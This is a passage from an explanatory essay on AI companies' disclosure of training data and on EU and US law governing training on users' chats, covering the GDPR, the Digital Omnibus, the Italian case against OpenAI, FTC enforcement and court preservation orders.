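Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition found, assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve cover how a company acquired its data, including which of its products supplied users' data, how it notified those users, what instructions it gave labelers and how it paid them. Another five cover the data's size, languages and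 subjects, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it.

| Company | Acquiring the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

OpenAI's 8 percent means it met one of twelve indicators. The scores cover models from 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published the summaries that the European Union now requires, so both might score somewhat higher today.

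The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but this overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. More than half of the indicators were new, some old ones had become stricter, and several low-scoring companies were new to the index. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

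The index measures disclosure, and a company can disclose something that isn't true. Outsiders have few ways to test such claims. They can check whether a model predicts a particular text unusually well, which might mean that the text was in its training data, but Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings. A model's output can also contain clues. An early version of the Tamil chatbot generated replies stating that OpenAI had built it, which could mean that its training data included ChatGPT's answers. But those answers are also common on the web, so their presence wouldn't prove that anyone had copied them deliberately.

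The training data behind downloadable models is also hard to trace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The same report describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full release is possible, at least for a publicly funded project.

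Developers have several reasons for secrecy. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to name sources. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors. Orr notes that xAI has argued in court that a disclosure law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Vendors' contracts may forbid publication, and no developer could responsibly publish its users' chats.

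These reasons justify keeping the data itself private, but they are weaker grounds for refusing to describe it. IBM competes in the same industry and met every indicator on data. Disclosure was easier for IBM because it sells mainly to businesses, which want assurances about training data, and has no popular consumer chatbot supplying millions of private conversations. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that companies have considerable freedom in how much they disclose.

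A developer could also let an independent auditor test its records without publishing any data. The auditor would pick 300 training examples at random and try to trace each one to its author and the permission behind it. If 1 percent of the whole dataset were untraceable, the chance of finding no failures would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Tracing every example in the sample would therefore be good evidence that at least 99 percent of the dataset had a traceable origin. The auditor would have to draw the sample from the files used to train the model, because otherwise the developer could leave out its worst-documented data.

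## What does the law require of developers who train on customer prompts?

In the European Union, a developer needs a legal basis before it trains on a chat that contains personal data. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so developers there are mainly liable for breaking their own promises or state rules. The EU and California also require developers to publish a description of their training data.

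### Consent or legitimate interests

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, recognises six legal bases for processing personal data. Developers who train on chats generally choose between two of them, consent and legitimate interests.

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what they are agreeing to, and by a clear action. They must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. In a 2019 case about the lottery company Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. A training switch that is on by default has the same flaw, so a developer can't claim that everyone who left it on has consented.

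A developer that relies on legitimate interests doesn't need anyone's agreement, but it has to pass a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) how the test applies to AI. Suppose the tenant and Daniel Marsh live in the EU, and the developer wants to train on her request exactly as she typed it.

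The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This step is relatively easy, because the EDPB lists developing a chatbot to assist users as an interest that may qualify.

Next, the developer must show that it needs the personal data and that no less intrusive method would work as well. The request itself may pass this test, because real prompts produced a better assistant than FLAN's did in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and even the synthetic prompts in that experiment started from real ones. Marsh's name and address probably fail, since a model would learn just as much about polite emails from a made-up name and address.

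Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the tenant and Marsh. The result depends heavily on what those two could reasonably expect. The tenant has an account and could have opted out, but the EDPB warns that putting something in a privacy policy doesn't prove that users expect it. Marsh has no relationship with the developer and doesn't know that the chat exists.

Safeguards can tip this balance in the developer's favour. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with fake ones, leaving time between collecting data and using it so that people can object, and offering an unconditional opt-out. However, a safeguard doesn't count if the GDPR already requires it. If the duty to use no more data than necessary means removing Marsh's name, removing it can't also count at the third step.

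On this reading, the developer could probably defend training on the email with an invented name and address if it had clearly told the tenant and respected her setting, but it would struggle to defend using the real ones. The Opinion leaves each case to the regulators, so a developer can't be certain in advance.

### The added rule for sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other subjects unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but legitimate interests are not. If the tenant mentions that the cold has made her baby's asthma worse, the developer needs both a legal basis and an exception to process that prompt.

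The GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data could apply to a whole collection of chats, even if only some of them contain such data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Mireshghallah and colleagues found sensitive topics in almost 15 percent of the WildChat conversations they sampled. Their categories don't match the GDPR's exactly, but any large collection of chats will contain some health data. No filter catches everything, so a strict reading would make it very hard to train on chats by default.

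### The proposed Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position is not law. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that this should happen in February 2027.

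The Council's text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. According to KIberblick's German analysis *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a developer relying on legitimate interests would still have to balance them against other people's interests, because that legal basis requires it. Developers would also have to offer safeguards and a right to object, whichever legal basis they used.

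The bigger change would allow training data to contain sensitive data incidentally, so the mention of asthma would no longer put the whole dataset at risk. Developers still couldn't set out to collect such data, and a developer that found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

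In *AI*, noyb calls the text a "digital expropriation". It argues that the promised safeguards add nothing because the GDPR already contains them, which is persuasive. It also argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally win. That goes further than KIberblick's reading, under which a regulator could still find that a particular developer had failed the balancing test. But a regulator might hesitate to do so after legislators had named AI training as a legitimate purpose.

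noyb also says that the text had Germany's support, whereas Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both accounts may contain some truth. The German objections that Rudl and KIberblick describe concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so Germany could have rejected the package without opposing its clause on AI training.

Another proposed article deals with *pseudonymised* data, in which a code replaces the details that identify someone. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that couldn't work out who it was about. This probably wouldn't free a developer to send chats to a data vendor after removing the account details. Marsh's name would still be in the text, and KIberblick notes that companies processing data on someone else's behalf, as a vendor usually does, would remain under the GDPR.

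### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating OpenAI on March 30, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with more information for users and a form that let Europeans object to training on their data.

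The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2, 2024 and announced that December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quotes the regulator's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also objected to OpenAI's privacy policy, its lack of age checks and its failure to report a data breach, and told the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

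OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the judges considered only the first ground, whether the Garante had the authority to act.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mostly with the regulator of the EU country where it has its main office. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish office in February 2024, about nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier breaches, but the court held that it should have transferred the case to Ireland.

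The court never decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, so Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is misleading when it describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. ADVANT Nctm expected the allegations to pass to the Irish regulator, so this central question was still open three years after the investigation began.

### Keeping promises under American law

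The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives its customers if it promises not to train on their chats and then trains on them anyway. A practice can be unfair even without a false statement if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

In February 2024, the FTC applied this to training in a post called *AI (and other) Companies*. It warned companies against starting to use existing data for AI training and telling people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024). The post is guidance, not a binding rule, but the principle is old. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) cites the case of Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics,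 which changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data without notifying them. In the 2004 settlement, the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting out their information.

Anthropic's 2025 change looks fairly safe by this standard because it was neither hidden nor retroactive, though a preselected switch might still mislead people. A company that changed its training terms on a secondary page and applied them to old chats without telling anyone would be at much greater risk.

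The FTC can seek the deletion of models, a stronger remedy than recovering small profits. In 2021, it settled allegations that Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever, had misled people about when it used facial recognition and had kept photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

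Those companies agreed to delete their models, so the cases don't show that a court would impose the same remedy on an unwilling developer. Deletion would also be much harder to justify for a chat model. If 1,000 of its 10 million training chats came from users who had opted out, deleting the model would destroy what it had learned from the other 99.99 percent. A judge might prefer a fine for breaking an earlier order, or a requirement to exclude the chats from the next model. Still, the threat of deletion gives developers a reason to keep records of which chats they're allowed to train on.

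Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas over possible consumer harms. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), her source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify.

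A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing. The investigation appears to be mainly about safety incidents, so it may never examine training on chats. But the privacy documents would let the FTC compare what the companies told users with what they did, including in the case of the ChatGPT images that OpenAI's agents posted online.

### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission issued the template for this summary in July 2025. California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026 and applies to generative AI systems available to Californians.

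| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data | Whether the developer trained on chats with the model or data from its other products, and which services it came from | No separate question, but the developer must describe its sources |
| Personal information | No yes-or-no question | Whether the datasets include any |
| Paid labeling | No separate heading | Types of labels, and whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
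| Amount of data | Broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, which can be a general range |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which models made it | Whether the developer used it |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The EU's template is better for finding out whether a company trains on chats, because it has a direct question about them, while California's law is better on personal information. In the landlord email example, a developer would have to disclose in the EU that it had used chats and in California that its data contained personal information, but neither disclosure would tell the tenant whether the developer had used her chat.

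The amounts that developers report in the EU template provide little information. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one had 10,000 times as much data as the other. InstructGPT's demonstrations came to about 620,000 tokens. A dataset of that size could change how a model answers everyone without visibly affecting the total.

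OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, uses this format and lists ChatGPT as a source, so users can learn that conversations like theirs may have helped train the model.

The same summary confirms that OpenAI still buys human work, but it doesn't include how much of the data came from labelers. The template doesn't require that breakdown, and it doesn't cover labelers' pay or instructions.

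Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies over general-purpose models. California's law has no penalty of its own, so enforcement will probably depend on the state's general rules against unfair competition. xAI has challenged the law in court.

### Access, objection and erasure

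The GDPR gives the tenant a right to a copy of her data, normally within a month. Her chat history is easy to provide. The training example is harder to provide if the developer has separated it from her account, and the GDPR doesn't require a company to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. The tenant can help the developer find the data by providing information such as the text of her message.

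Marsh has the same right, even though he never used the chatbot. He could give the developer his name and address and ask it to search for them, but he would first have to suspect that it had his details. The GDPR generally requires a company to tell people when it has obtained their personal data from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer would probably rely on that exception for the millions of people whom users mention. The EDPB stresses that the exception is narrow, but contacting everyone would require the developer to search private chats for names and addresses.

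People can also object when a company relies on legitimate interests. They have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Account holders who have a training switch can opt out without giving a reason. Marsh would have to write to the developer and explain, for example, that a former tenant has harassed him and he doesn't want his address to spread.

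If his objection succeeded, he could ask for erasure. The developer would also have to pass the request on to the vendor that received the prompt, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. People can also demand erasure in other situations, such as when a company has processed their data unlawfully.

Regulators have disagreed about whether the right to erasure applies to the finished model. In July 2024, the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so a request for erasure can't apply to the model itself. The EDPB rejected such a general rule five months later. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is "insignificant", but it doesn't give a number. The threshold matters because developers can't reliably remove one person's data from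 a model.

California residents have a right to make a business delete personal information, but only information it collected from them. The tenant could use this right for her chat, but Marsh couldn't use it for his details in that chat because the tenant provided them.

### When a business customer is involved

European law divides responsibility between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a housing charity uses a chatbot through a business account, the charity is normally the controller and the developer its processor. Their contract must require the developer to use the data only as the charity instructs, to help the charity respond to people's requests about their data, and to delete or return the data when the service ends.

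A processor that uses data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis, which is one reason developers don't train on business data by default. If a letting agency shares tenants' messages with a developer in return for free tokens, the agency must have a lawful ground for passing them on and must tell its tenants. The developer must be able to justify training on the messages. The agency's contractual promise that it has permission doesn't create that permission, though it may settle who pays if something goes wrong.

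According to the EDPB, a company that deploys someone else's model should also check whether the developer built it unlawfully, if the model still contains personal data. The check could cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. A small letting agency can do little more than read the developer's public summary and search for rulings, so vague summaries create a legal problem for customers as well as frustrating researchers.

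### Orders to keep deleted chats

Deletion can also conflict with a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations could contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted.

The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most API customers. It didn't affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. The people who lost control over their data were therefore mostly those with little power to negotiate. One user tried to intervene on privacy grounds, but the judge refused. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost that June.

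OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The publishers suing OpenAI sought a sample of 20 million older conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and provide only the relevant chats, but Magistrate Judge Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

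Removing identifying details from that many chats will leave some behind. If a tenth of the chats contained such details, a filter that caught 95 percent of those chats would still miss 100,000. A court order restricts who can see the chats, but someone who deleted a chat about an illness would probably not have expected lawyers in a copyright case to read it.

The orders didn't let OpenAI train on the preserved chats, but they do show that a company can keep a promise to delete chats within 30 days only if no court forbids it. For European users, such an order could conflict with the GDPR. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure to meet a legal obligation, but only one under the law of the EU or a member state, so an American order wouldn't qualify. A separate exception for data needed for legal claims would give OpenAI a better argument, though keeping every user's chats for one lawsuit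 could still be disproportionate.

### What enforcement has achieved

European and US regulators would probably both fault a developer that trained on chats after users had opted out, the Europeans because it ignored an objection and the Americans because it broke a promise. Both could also seek remedies that affect the model. The EDPB says that regulators may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data and, if partial erasure isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate. Retraining the model may be enough instead.

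If a developer clearly disclosed its practices and then trained on Marsh's name, a European regulator could still find that the developer didn't need the name. The FTC would have a much weaker case, because the developer had kept its word and had never promised Marsh anything.

Fines have achieved little so far. After the Italian ruling, Cross-Border Data Forum summed up European enforcement against generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count leaves out the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. But neither decision has produced a settled rule on training with users' chats.

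Regulators have had more effect when they acted quickly. The Garante's 2023 order led OpenAI, within weeks, to offer Europeans a way to object. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok. X suspended the processing within days, and in September it made the suspension permanent for posts it had processed between May and August. The regulator asked for the EDPB's Opinion at the same time.

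Courts don't always side with privacy groups. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, ruling preliminarily that legitimate interests could justify the training. The decision helps developers, but it is a poor guide to private conversations because people who post publicly on Facebook expect strangers to read their posts. The tenant was writing to a chatbot about a boiler, and her landlord had no part in writing the prompt.
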